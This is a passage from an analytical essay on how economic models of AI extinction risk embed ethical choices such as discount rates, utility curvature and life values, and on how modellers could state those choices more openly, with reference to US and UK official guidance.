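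An earlier draft by Millner, *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, shows how this works with two camps. Each camp judges this year's welfare by its own standards but next year's by a mixture of both camps' standards. The camps in each later year do the same, so the standards applied to a benefit in the distant future have been mixed many times, and the original differences disappear.

Suppose one camp multiplies welfare by 0.99 for each year of delay, the other multiplies it by 0.97, and each gives the two views equal weight. For distant years, both camps then multiply by 0.98 per year, a discount rate of about 2%. Gamma discounting would end at the patient camp's 1%. The difference shrinks if each camp has only slight doubt about its own view, because the shared rate is then close to the patient camp's.

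Curvature, γ, does not average out in the same way. If consumption keeps growing, the two camps together end up discounting distant goods using the lower of their two values of γ. An extra dollar for someone thousands of times richer than people today counts for almost nothing at the higher value, so nearly all the weight on that dollar comes from the camp with the lower value.

The agreement depends on the moral premise that a planner ought to give weight to judgments they now think mistaken. A planner who is certain that all generations count equally has no reason to accept this premise. The theorem also concerns only the long run, whereas most of the welfare in Jones's base case comes in the next fifty years.

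Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, review several methods for combining moral views about time and find that they agree that risk-free discount rates for the long run should be very low. That would answer many questions about climate policy but far fewer about AI, because a low rate can raise or lower Jones's cutoff, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives.

### Moral uncertainty

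Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what a person should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports an option. The rule is a version of expected utility that uses moral theories in place of states of the world. The planner gives each theory a credence (the probability that it is true), multiplies that credence by its score for each option, adds up the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total.

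To add up scores from different moral theories, the planner needs them in the same units, and the theories do not supply shared units. Three planners who use Jones's base case with γ at 1.01, 2 and 3 have cutoffs of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% for 10% growth. An undecided planner gives each view a credence of one third. The table shows this planner's cutoff under several rules for combining the views.

| How the undecided planner combines the three views | Cutoff |
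|---|---|
| Average the three values of γ, then calculate | 4.9% |
| Average the three cutoffs | 13.9% |
| Adopt only if all three views favour it | 1.9% |
| Adopt if at least two of the three favour it | 4.9% |
| Adopt if any one of the three favours it | 35% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, with an extra dollar today worth the same on every view | 17.6% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, with the gain from a safe AI worth the same on every view | 3.9% |

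The last two rows use the same rule, credences and forecasts, and differ only in the unit. If the common unit is an extra dollar today, the view with γ = 1.01 supplies 89% of the total gain from a safe AI, because it has by far the highest ceiling on utility. If the gain from a safe AI instead has the same value on all three views, the two cautious views dominate the result, because on those views the loss from extinction is much larger relative to that gain.

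Averaging the cutoffs is the same as using expected choiceworthiness with another unit, one that makes the whole future with a safe AI worth the same on every view. Averaging therefore takes a position on how the theories compare, though it may look neutral. Some philosophers would instead rescale the theories so that every theory's scores vary by the same amount across the available options. With only two options, adopting or refusing, this is equivalent to a majority vote, and the cutoff is 4.9%.

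Freeman and Groom's distinction applies to the three values of γ in the first row. Averaging them would be reasonable if they were noisy measurements of a single fact, and more data would then bring them closer together. But if they are moral positions about how much the consumption of very rich people matters, using their average of 2 means choosing one of those positions over the others.

The planner must also decide which views to include. Adding a cautious fourth view, with γ = 2.5 and a cutoff of 2.9%, lowers the average cutoff from 13.9% to 11.2%, even though there is no new evidence.

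### When one extreme theory decides everything

Expected choiceworthiness also has a weakness that philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory with enormous stakes can determine the outcome even if the planner thinks it is almost certainly false. In Jones's base case, total welfare with 10% growth is infinite if γ is 0.8 or less, because the value of consumption then grows at least as fast as discounting shrinks it. A planner who is 99% sure that γ should be 2 but gives a 1% probability to γ = 0.7 must therefore accept any risk of extinction short of certainty.

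Conversely, if the 1% goes to a view on which extinction is infinitely bad, the planner must refuse any risk. A planner who gives 1% to each view must compare an infinite gain with an infinite loss, and the rule gives no answer. Restricting the list to theories with finite stakes avoids this problem, but it excludes moral views because they are inconvenient for the arithmetic. Weitzman's curve similarly excludes negative discount rates.

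Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored an alternative in which the planner imagines a negotiation between representatives of the theories. In the standard model of bargaining, which John Nash proposed in 1950, the parties choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Doubling all of one party's scores doubles the product for every option, so the choice stays the same and the planner doesn't need a common unit.

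The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the AI carries a 10% risk, the representative for γ = 1.01 wants to adopt it, the other two do not, and the three have nothing else to trade. If no agreement means no AI, the two cautious representatives have nothing to gain from a deal, and the planner rejects the AI. If no agreement means that a company launches the AI anyway, the representative for γ = 1.01 has nothing to gain from a deal, and the AI goes ahead.

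Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2009, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to the planner's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote on many issues. To protect minorities, the delegates act as if an option with 40% of the votes had a 40% chance of winning, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Every vote then seems worth having, so a majority has a reason to make concessions instead of ignoring everyone else. A theory with infinite stakes and 1% of the seats has only 1% of the votes to offer, which limits fanaticism. But someone has to imagine what the delegates would agree to, and two people who imagine the same parliament could easily report different decisions.

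Trading does help when there are more than two options. Suppose that launching an AI now carries a 3% risk of extinction, and waiting two years would reduce the risk to 1%. The table gives expected welfare on each view, where 100 is the welfare of a world that never adopts the AI.

| View | Never adopt | Launch now, 3% risk | Wait two years, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 100 | 149.3 | 150.3 |
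| γ = 2 | 100 | 102.0 | 103.7 |
| γ = 3 | 100 | 98.9 | 100.7 |

If the only options are to launch now or never, the three views split two to one. If a two-year delay is also possible, it is the best option under all three, so the planner doesn't need a common unit, a fallback or a parliament. This agreement depends on how much safer the AI becomes during the delay. If waiting reduced the risk only to 2.5%, a planner with γ = 1.01 would launch now, one with γ = 2 would wait, and one with γ = 3 would never adopt the AI. The undecided planner would again have to choose how to combine the views.

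## Discount rates and life values taken from government guidance

Modellers who don't want to choose between ethical views, or combine them, can use the discount rates and life values that governments require their own officials to use. Economists often do this. In his 2025 paper, Jones takes his $10 million per life from the figures American agencies use for safety policy. Modellers who borrow official figures don't have to defend their own, and critics find it harder to claim that the numbers were picked to suit the conclusion. But the officials who write the guidance have to answer the same ethical questions, and their answers differ between countries and over time.

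### Circular A-4

The main US document is Circular A-4, in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies do the calculation twice, at annual discount rates of 3% and 7%. OMB took the 3% from the return on government bonds over the previous thirty years, as an indicator of how people trade present consumption against later consumption. It took the 7% from the average pre-tax return on private capital, as a measure of what the money could have earned elsewhere.

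OMB revised the circular in November 2023, under President Biden. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* lists a lower discount rate of 2%, guidance on how regulations affect different groups, and advice on when agencies can count effects abroad. According to The National Law Review, OMB dropped the 7% rate and let the rate for very distant effects fall to 1.1%. The revision also allowed agencies to give extra weight to gains for poorer people. With a γ of 1.4, a dollar for someone on half the median income counts about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for someone on the median.

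According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. President Trump had ordered the change. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports an objection from experts that a federal statute, the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, sets requirements for guidance of this kind. In April, OMB's director, Vought (2025), also brought back the 1992 version of the companion circular on spending programmes, with its 7% discount rate, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

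A dollar of harm 100 years from now is worth about 14 cents today at a 2% discount rate, 5 cents at 3% and a tenth of a cent at 7%. Replacing the 2% rate with the earlier rates of 3% and 7% therefore cut the official value of that harm by about 60% at 3% and by more than 99% at 7%.

Critics have attacked the ethics of the 2003 rates from opposite directions. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, objected that OMB allowed rates as low as 1% for effects on later generations on "ethical grounds", with no economic or empirical rationale. It asked whether we would have wanted our poorer ancestors to accept a 1% return on their savings for our benefit. That is a fair objection if our descendants will be richer than us, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave no descendants.

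The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a think tank that also favours free markets, complained that market rates leave out young children and people not yet born. In its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft*, it wrote that by relying on market data, agencies had "concealed the normative nature of the discounting decision". The institute made the same complaint about the 2023 draft, because OMB had used the same method to get its 2% rate.

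The restored 3% discount rate is now hard to defend as either a description of the market or an ethical judgment. It is based on bond yields from before 2003, which are out of date, and OMB never offered it as an ethical judgment.

### The Green Book

The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, is more open about where its discount rate comes from. It starts from the Ramsey rule and adds an allowance for risk, which the Treasury calls L. In June 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommended new values for most parts of the rate.

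| Part of the rate | Existing value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Utility curvature (γ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Risk allowance (L) | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The recommended parts add up to 2.875%, which Freeman and Groom rounded to 3% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules. The University of York (2026) reports that the government has lowered the headline rate to 3%, and Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) dates the announcement to 4 September.

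The recommended rate falls to 2.5% for effects more than 30 years away and to 2.25% after 75 years. At these rates, a pound of harm a century from now is worth about 8 pence today. Freeman and Groom propose a lower schedule, starting at 1.5%, for "social insurance" projects, whose benefits are greatest when society is doing badly. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. On that schedule, the same pound of harm is worth about 34 pence.

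The change in γ hardly matters for a railway but matters a great deal for AI. In Jones's base case, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for 10% growth is 36% if γ is 1 and 17% if γ is 1.25. It would be 15% at 1.3, a second value that the Green Book had been using to compare gains to richer and poorer people living now. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both purposes, partly for simplicity. That is reasonable for British project appraisal, but they were not trying to determine how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth.

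The Green Book also discounts health at a lower rate than money, on the ground that a healthy year doesn't lose value as people get richer. The health rate starts at 1.5%. At a constant 1.5%, 1,000 deaths a century from now count as much as about 226 deaths today, while at 7% they count as much as one. Freeman and Groom would instead convert health into money, let its value rise each year, and discount it like everything else. If its value rose by 2% a year, their method would give almost the same result under the old rates. An economist who borrows the headline rate but keeps the value of life constant would discount deaths much more heavily than the British government does.

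### Official values of a life

American agencies use similar values for a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley give the 2021 figures as $11.8 million at the Department of Transportation, about $12.2 million at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and about $12.1 million at the Department of Health and Human Services. The Department of Transportation also publishes a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

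With consumption of $40,000 a year and the other base-case inputs, the department's main figure gives a cutoff of 4.1%, its lowest figure gives 6.4%, and its highest gives 3.0%. A planner who estimates the risk at 5% would therefore adopt the AI using the lowest figure and reject it using the highest.

The agencies also decide whether to value all deaths equally. The EPA and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher value for cancer risks than for accident risks, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, but nobody has officially decided whether it applies to death caused by AI.

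### The case from ordinary cost-benefit rules

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments could justify spending far more to prevent catastrophes under their existing cost-benefit rules. The safety measures they propose cost less than $400 billion and pass the cost-benefit test even at the lowest official life value and the highest official discount rate, and even if only Americans already alive count.

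Shulman and Thornley base their estimate of catastrophic risk mainly on figures from the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the risk over the next century at 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. A typical American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

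The weakest step is the estimated size of the risk reduction. To defend a cut of 0.1 percentage points, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. Their own best guess is five in 1,000. Neither figure is measured. Under their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points. That is 3% of a risk of 1.85% a decade, but more than half of a risk of 0.1%.

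Of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion goes to biosecurity and only $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so the result for the whole package is mostly about pandemics. The AI spending needs its own justification, but the required reduction in risk is small. At the same settings, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

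Their democratic case for relying on willingness to pay is that voters would not accept the alternative for long. To achieve tiny reductions in risk, a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important might raise taxes sharply, cut pensions and medical care, and hold back useful technologies.

One objection is that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out what many people find worst about extinction. Someone may think that a generation that ended humanity would betray its ancestors and descendants, and a death count doesn't capture this. Shulman and Thornley respond by counting what citizens would pay because of their moral commitments. If each American would give $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. As a precedent, they cite the US Department of Justice, which considered what people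 who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. But this method counts only what citizens are willing to pay, so someone who thinks extinction is far worse than most citizens do will still find the total too low.

A more practical objection, which is probably true, is that these calculations persuade civil servants, who have to apply such tests, much more than voters or politicians. This is a reason to make other arguments as well, but it doesn't cast doubt on the calculation.

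Shulman and Thornley go further and ask people who give great weight to future generations to accept the limit permanently, even after governments have funded everything that passes the test. They think this would reassure other citizens and sacrifice little safety, because the best measures already pass and each extra one achieves less. If one programme has halved the danger from engineered pathogens, a second that also halves it removes only half as much risk as it would have alone. The argument is strong for detection systems and safer laboratories, but weaker for a decision to delay AI, which could mean large losses for present people and a large reduction in risk.

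### What transfers badly to AI

Governments wrote these rules for projects that leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. Before the discount rate review, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) recorded complaints that officials lacked clear guidance on "transformational" schemes. In IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a group of British actuaries asks whether tools for incremental decisions suit transformational change.

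Freeman and Groom say there may be no standard rate for the largest projects, partly because such projects may affect the economy's growth rate. For these projects, and for effects more than 125 years away, they recommend an explicit welfare analysis instead. The 3% rate assumes growth of 1.5% a year. If AI raised growth to 10%, the same γ and time preference would give a rate of 13% before any adjustment for risk. An economist who cites the Green Book's rate in an AI model is applying it where its reviewers advise against relying on it.

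The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) notes that under the 2003 circular, agencies focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 181,500 lives saved counts only Americans. The same reduction in risk would save about 5 million lives worldwide, so the main total leaves out more than 96% of them. A $1 trillion measure with the same effect would therefore fail the US cost-benefit test, although a group of countries that shared the cost could find it worthwhile.

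In Jones's model, counting only Americans does not change the acceptable risk of extinction as long as everyone shares the gains and the danger equally. The result is different if only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, get the faster growth while everyone shares the risk. If people everywhere otherwise live as they do in the base case, an American planner who ignores foreigners still accepts a 4.9% risk, while a planner who counts everyone equally accepts about 0.2%.

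A model that adds the risk of AI catastrophe to the Green Book's discount rate may count some of that risk twice, because the rate's 1% allowance was partly for disaster. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* mentions natural disasters and a small premium, included because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with incomes. Freeman and Groom conclude that the allowance contains the risk of extinction, individual deaths and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". If the whole 1% were a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century, which the Treasury surely doesn't believe.

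An economist might add the Green Book's 1% allowance for catastrophic risk to its 0.5% time preference and use 1.5% instead of 0.5% in Jones's model, which already counts extinction and ordinary deaths. If births are ignored, the highest acceptable extinction risk for an AI that also halves the death rate would then fall from 37% to 25%, so a planner who puts the risk at 30% would reject the AI instead of adopting it. Mortality hidden in Nordhaus's discount rate has the same effect. Nobody can tell how much of the 1% covers other dangers, such as asteroids, that do belong in the model.

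Freeman and Groom recommend keeping the Green Book's L at 1% but changing its meaning. It would become a premium for projects whose benefits shrink when the economy does badly, and the separate −0.5% would account for economic disasters. A model that cited L in 2025 and another that cites it after such a change would contain the same number with different meanings.

The reason for using a lower discount rate for social insurance may not apply to spending on AI safety. Pandemic preparedness is especially valuable because it helps people when they are poor and an extra pound matters more. If a dangerous AI had first made everybody rich, preventing a disaster would protect lives in a rich society. Those lives would still be worth protecting, and by the usual estimates people would pay more to protect them, but that is a reason to place a higher value on each life, not to use a lower discount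 rate.

### Whether official numbers deserve deference

There are good reasons to use official values. Elected governments are responsible for them, and OMB's 2023 revision of its guidance went through public comment and outside review. American presidents since Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules for failing to do so properly. If every agency uses the same life value, the government can compare spending on AI safety with spending on road safety. An analyst who must use an official rate also cannot adjust it to make a favoured policy pass.

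Freeman and Groom want the Green Book to give one rate for each level of risk and each date, and to drop the extra calculation that sets time preference to zero. They think the result should reflect the Treasury's "single best view" of social welfare. Projects that affect later generations would report their undiscounted effects over time, so people could discuss fairness separately. This would make clear who is responsible for the ethical choice, but ministers would no longer see how much the result depends on it.

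Government guidance restrains analysts less when they can choose which government to follow. In 2024, an economist could have cited official guidance for a γ of either 1 (UK) or 1.4 (US), which give base-case cutoffs of 36% and 12%, respectively.

Democratic legitimacy doesn't settle which discount rate is right, since elected administrations chose both OMB's 2% and the 7% that replaced it. It gives American officials a reason to follow whichever circular is in force. It is a much weaker guide for a model of what humanity should accept, because people in other countries and people not yet born had no part in choosing either government.

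These changes matter more the further ahead the benefits lie. With the lowest official life value, Shulman and Thornley's ten-year programme is worth $646 billion at a 7% discount rate, about $945 billion at 3% and about $1.04 trillion at 2%. The highest figure is 1.6 times the lowest, and the programme passes a cost-benefit test under every recent version of the American rules. For a harm a century away, lowering the rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the value of prevention by about 120.

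## How openly the models state their value choices, and how to state them better

Modellers who borrow official values still have to tell readers which inputs are ethical choices. The table shows how five papers on AI catastrophe do this. In the main results of all five, a world without humans scores zero.

| | Jones, 2023 | Jones, 2025 | Growiec and Prettner | Bostrom | *The Paradox of Doom* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
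| Utility curvature (γ) | About 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.7 to 2, preferably 1.5 | 0 or 0.26, for years of life | No value needed |
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 1 point above the birth rate, or 0.45 below it | About 1% | 0.2% to 5%, preferably 3% | 0, 1.5% and 3% | 0 |
| Support for γ | The macroeconomics literature | None | Estimates from individual behaviour | The health economics literature | None needed |
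| Support for ρ | None | None | None | None | Left out for simplicity |
| Whose welfare counts | Everyone, including new people | People alive now, plus one future generation in a variant | Humankind, by total or average | People alive now | One person, a dynasty, a genetic lineage or all humanity |
| Ethical language | Calls the planner utilitarian | Calls the baseline selfish | Call the study normative | Declares a person-affecting stance | Name total and average utilitarianism |
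| Values varied | γ and ρ | Value of life, weight on future people | γ and ρ | ρ, curvature, weight on the worse off | Whose future counts |

Bostrom's 0.26 measures how fast extra years of life lose value, while the other curvatures measure how fast extra consumption does, so they are not comparable. At 0.26, doubling a lifespan makes it 1.67 times as valuable. A life of 1,400 years then counts for about 14 times as much as a life of 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk in his simplest model falls from 97% to 93%.

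The symbols also make comparison harder. Growiec and Prettner use θ for utility curvature in one paper, but in *The Paradox of Doom* they use it for how far a planner favours the total view over the average view. They explain that the discount rate in the first paper is net of population growth. A rate of 3% can therefore describe either an average-view planner with a time preference of 3%, or a total-view planner with a time preference of 4% and a population growing by 1% a year.

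### Where the charge of disguise is fair

When these authors disguise a value judgment, in the sense defined earlier, they usually do it by attaching an adjective to a parameter value. Growiec and Prettner call a γ of 1.5 "realistic" and a discount rate of 3% "reasonable". Bostrom calls 3% "medium" and 1.5% "low". In his 2025 draft, Jones calls γ = 2 and a 1% discount rate "more conventional" inputs and cites no source for either.

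These adjectives can mislead because people disagree about what rate is normal. The discounting specialists in Drupp's survey gave a median time preference of 0.5%, so Bostrom's "low" rate is three times the median and Growiec and Prettner's "reasonable" one is six times. Bostrom's rate is easier to defend because his planner discounts only the later years of people now alive, and those people's own impatience is relevant evidence about how much to discount those years.

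Growiec and Prettner give the clearest example of a value choice presented as an empirical finding. Their introduction describes a planner whose utility has no ceiling (a γ of 1 or less) as "counterfactual", although the median specialist in Drupp's survey chose exactly 1. They also cite Raj Chetty for their preferred value of 1.5, but his average estimate from labour supply was about 1. They qualify this later, but someone who reads only the introduction will think that evidence has ruled out the low values.

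The criticism is weaker for their safety spending figures, where they use γ = 1 because it gives a lower estimate than the one they believe. That choice works against their conclusion that the world spends too little.

Jones's 2023 working paper is open about γ, since the first finding in its introduction is that curvature matters a great deal. Its wording is less careful. Jones writes of how much risk "society is willing to bear", but he has calculated what a planner with certain weights would accept. A reader could easily mistake this property of the formula for a finding about people's actual preferences.

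In the 2025 draft, Jones is open about his value choice on future generations but not about those on curvature (γ) or discounting. He runs simulations partly to show that his main result is robust, but every run in a set uses the same γ, discount rate and weight on future people.

Bostrom is mostly open about his value judgments, declaring his stance and arguing for many of his choices. For example, he considers four ways in which the length of a life might make someone badly off, and so entitled to extra weight: having few years left, having lived few years, having a short life in total, or dying before about 70. Under the last, which he calls the "full cup" view, years after 70 add little, and the best date for launching a superintelligence would be significantly later. He rejects this view because he thinks people dislike extreme old age mainly for the illness and loneliness that come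 with it, which he expects advanced AI to remove. Because he states these premises, readers who disagree can see which one they dispute.

He is less open about his decision to leave out digital minds. He sets them aside as "arcane", along with theology and the idea that we live in a simulation, because such topics are harder to handle and would obscure simpler points. He adds that he thinks they are important, but this explanation still makes a choice about whose welfare counts look like a choice about the paper's scope.

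In the introduction to *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner note that extinction intuitively seems worse than the sum of the deaths, because it would also end human history and heritage. They then ask whether the past matters only through what it offers the living, and their formulas give heritage no value. Neither they nor the other authors claim that evidence supports this zero, so they omit a value judgment rather than disguise it. The omission may do as much harm, because readers rarely question a number that isn't listed among the inputs.

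### How the results travel

Most people will learn about these models from summaries. In September 2026, Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, explained Jones's results in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. He puts γ in plain terms by asking whether more material abundance keeps making life better or stops helping at some point, like the fifth slice of pizza. He tells readers that a one-in-three chance of catastrophe is worth taking only if abundance keeps making life better. This explanation is clearer than any in the papers. But he calls that assumption a "standard economic" one, and he presents the $10 million value of a life as the figure the federal government uses.

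A week later, a reader asked Platypus Economics how people should share the gains from AI. Wolfers answered that the word "should" took the question "right out of economics and into ethics", where his doctorate gave him no special authority. This is the only question in the written post that he places outside economics.

The same post contains another ethical input. Wolfers writes that the costs and benefits of powerful AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, but gives no calculation. Even at the American rate of $10 million per life, the lives of all eight billion people on Earth come to $80 quadrillion. To reach one quintillion, he would need to count the equivalent of about 12 populations of that size, or add up the output of a vastly richer future with little discounting. Either way, the size of the estimate depends partly on how much weight future people are given.

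Wolfers also writes that a market "creates an equilibrium, not a moral judgement". He is discussing how income is divided, but the point applies equally to the wages used to estimate the value of a life and the interest rates used to set many discount rates.

Errors can also spread from one paper to another. Growiec and Prettner give the highest acceptable risk as 0.0028% at one point in their text, but as 0.28% in their table and closing discussion. Anyone who copied the first figure would be wrong by a factor of 100, and few readers would notice, because hardly anyone has a prior sense of what the number should be.

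### Labels and flip values

A modeller can start by labelling each input as a fact, a fact about people's values, a value judgment or a mixture, and by splitting mixtures such as Jones's effective discount rate into their parts. The headline result should then state its conditions. For the base case, it might read: "A planner who adds up the welfare of all humans, including those not yet born, and who thinks extinction is exactly as bad as the loss of their future years of life, should adopt this AI if the risk is below 4.9%."

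The modeller should also report flip values. An input's flip value is the value at which the decision changes if all other inputs stay the same. Suppose a planner puts the risk of extinction at 3% in the base case and therefore adopts the AI.

| Input | Base value | The planner rejects the AI if the input is | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | 10% a year | Below 4.7% | Forecast |
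| Utility curvature (γ) | 2 | Above 2.45 | Value judgment, informed by behaviour |
| Value of a year of life (v) | 6 years of consumption | Above 10.3 | Americans' values, applied to everyone |
| Time preference minus birth rate | 1% a year | Below −0.2% or above 29% | Value judgment minus a fact |
| Badness of extinction relative to separate deaths (k) | 1 | Above 1.7 | Value judgment |
| Digital welfare as a share of human welfare | 0 | Below −1.9% | Forecast combined with a value judgment |

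Almost any plausible rate of time preference leads this planner to the same decision, but a modest increase in the multiplier for extinction reverses it. The planner can therefore stop worrying about time preference and should give the multiplier much more thought.

If AI also halves the death rate, the decision is much more robust. The planner would then reject the AI only if k exceeded 13 or digital suffering exceeded 27% of human welfare. The medical forecast therefore deserves more research than the growth forecast, at least for a planner who puts the risk at 3%.

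Flip values don't account for inputs changing together. Neither a γ of 2.2 nor a v of 8 changes the planner's decision alone, but together they bring the cutoff just below 3%, and the planner rejects the AI. A modeller should therefore also test a few combinations that a single critic might plausibly hold.

They can also help readers spot errors. By the equation in Jones's 2025 model, the best level of safety spending in the baseline is zero if the value of a statistical life is below about $2.4 million. If the equation counted all ten years of spending, as it seems it should, that threshold would be about $24 million. The baseline value is $10 million, so the correction would change the best level of spending from a positive amount to zero.

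### Keeping factual and ethical uncertainty apart

Jones's simulations also show why a modeller should report uncertainty about values separately from uncertainty about risk. Adding one future generation raises average spending from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP. Keeping the selfish planner but letting the risk range up to 10%, which raises its average from 1% to 5%, gives 20.7%. The problem with units makes these levels doubtful, but the comparison still shows that counting the welfare of just one future generation has nearly the same effect as a fivefold increase in average risk. A reader who saw only the higher spending figure could not tell whether the modeller had assumed a greater risk or counted the welfare of future people.

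A better procedure is to fix an ethical view, run the model across all the factual uncertainty, and repeat this for each other view. Readers could then look up the distribution of results for their own view.

Pooling moral views makes a model's results hard to interpret, even when the modeller means well. Jones draws the value of a life at random, just as he draws the risk, and reports that spending at least 1% of GDP is best in 65.1% of the runs. If only facts varied, that percentage would summarise his uncertainty about the world. Because the value of a life varies too, the percentage partly reflects how often the computer drew each moral valuation, so it has no clear meaning as a probability.

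### Conclusions that hold across ethical views

A modeller can avoid choosing between views when they all lead to the same decision. In the earlier example, planners with three different values of γ all preferred a two-year delay. Jones describes a related result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) shows that delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, so this result supports considering a delay, though the right length still depends on how much the planner values what is at stake.

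The defence of the value of a statistical life as a lower bound works the same way, since selfish people and people who care about their descendants can support the same safety measure. This defence fails for a planner who expects AI successors to be better off than humans would have been, and it can fail on the average view.

Agreement across a large table may also mislead if every entry shares an assumption. Growiec and Prettner calculate the acceptable risk of immediate extinction for 80 combinations of γ, growth and discounting. In every combination with a γ of 1.5 or 2, it is about 0.3% or less. In every combination with a γ of 1 or less for which they get a result, it is at least 5.5%. But all 80 combinations value life in the same way, so they don't show that anybody with a γ of 1.5 or more must reject an AI with a 1% risk. With a year of life worth six years of consumption, the acceptable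 risk in their preferred case was 16%.

A conclusion from one model may also not hold in another. In Jones's model, a high γ makes the planner more cautious about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell study a different danger in *Existential Risk and Growth*. As Growiec and Prettner describe it, the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption and falls as society devotes more of its output to safety, and humanity avoids eventual extinction only if the share of output it consumes shrinks towards zero fast enough.

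Jones reports that Aschenbrenner and Trammell think faster growth may be best because it would carry humanity more quickly through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to face great danger but too poor to spend enough on safety. Bostrom explains that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption but still value extra years of life, so they spend more on protecting themselves. A high γ strengthens this effect. The same ethical input can therefore be a reason to refuse a risky AI in one model and to hurry growth in another, so a high γ does not always favor caution.

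### Asking the public

Where the views disagree, the modeller can ask people which one they hold. Few people have an opinion about k, but the modeller can turn its flip value into a question they can answer. For a planner who believes the risk is 3%, the question is roughly whether a 1% chance of extinction is worse than the certain but separate deaths of 130 million people. In the base case, those who say yes should reject the AI, and those who say no should adopt it.

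Schubert and colleagues found that answers about extinction change greatly with the wording, so a single survey would not be enough. A better method would be a panel of randomly chosen people who meet for several days, answer the same comparison in several forms, hear the arguments, and see what their answers imply for the decision. They could then revise answers whose consequences they rejected. The organisers should publish the full spread of final answers, since an average would hide the disagreement.

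A panel cannot include animals or people who have not been born, and a panel from one country cannot speak for the other countries that share the risk. Its members could be asked to consider the interests of those left out, but they would still decide how much weight to give those interests.

### Objections to stating values openly

**Modellers can choose a range that gives the result they want.** Although a range looks more honest than a single number, somebody still has to pick its ends, and the evidence often allows almost any choice. For time preference, *The Paradox of Doom* cites a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by an average of 33% a year, while macroeconomic models use about 5%. It adds that people seem more patient when surrounded by nature than in a city. With births set aside, Jones's base case gives a cutoff for acceptable risk of 5.7% at the 5% rate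 and 2.8% at the 33% rate. A modeller could therefore find a respectable citation for either approving or rejecting an AI with a 3% risk.

Reporting flip values is a good answer to this objection because it requires no range. The modeller reports the value at which the decision changes, and readers judge whether values beyond it are plausible. The modeller still chooses which inputs to test. Modellers could reduce this discretion by publishing the list of inputs before they run the model, and by including weights that are usually zero, such as those on animals and digital minds.

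Growiec and Prettner's 80 combinations of inputs give acceptable risks from about one in 700,000 to anything short of certainty. An official would learn very little from that table alone, but has a particular estimate of the risk and can ignore every input that does not change the decision at that estimate. This often leaves only one or two inputs. If these are ethical, the modeller has identified the source of the disagreement, and more modelling will not remove it. The official still has to decide, but hiding the disagreement would not have made the decision any better founded.

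Analysts have no mandate to choose values, which is a good reason for economists not to announce the correct γ but a poor reason to leave γ unlabelled. Wolfers makes a version of the first point when he says that on ethics he has one vote, like everyone else. But an economist who uses a conventional value without comment has still chosen it, and has made the choice harder for others to contest. Nobody needs a mandate to say what follows from a stated value. Elected governments have a better claim to choose the value itself, though only on behalf of their own citizens.

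Even with this reply, the analyst keeps some influence, because journalists usually report one number and the analyst decides which number goes in the abstract. That is a strong reason to put the ethical conditions in the same sentence as the number, so that a reporter would have to delete them on purpose.
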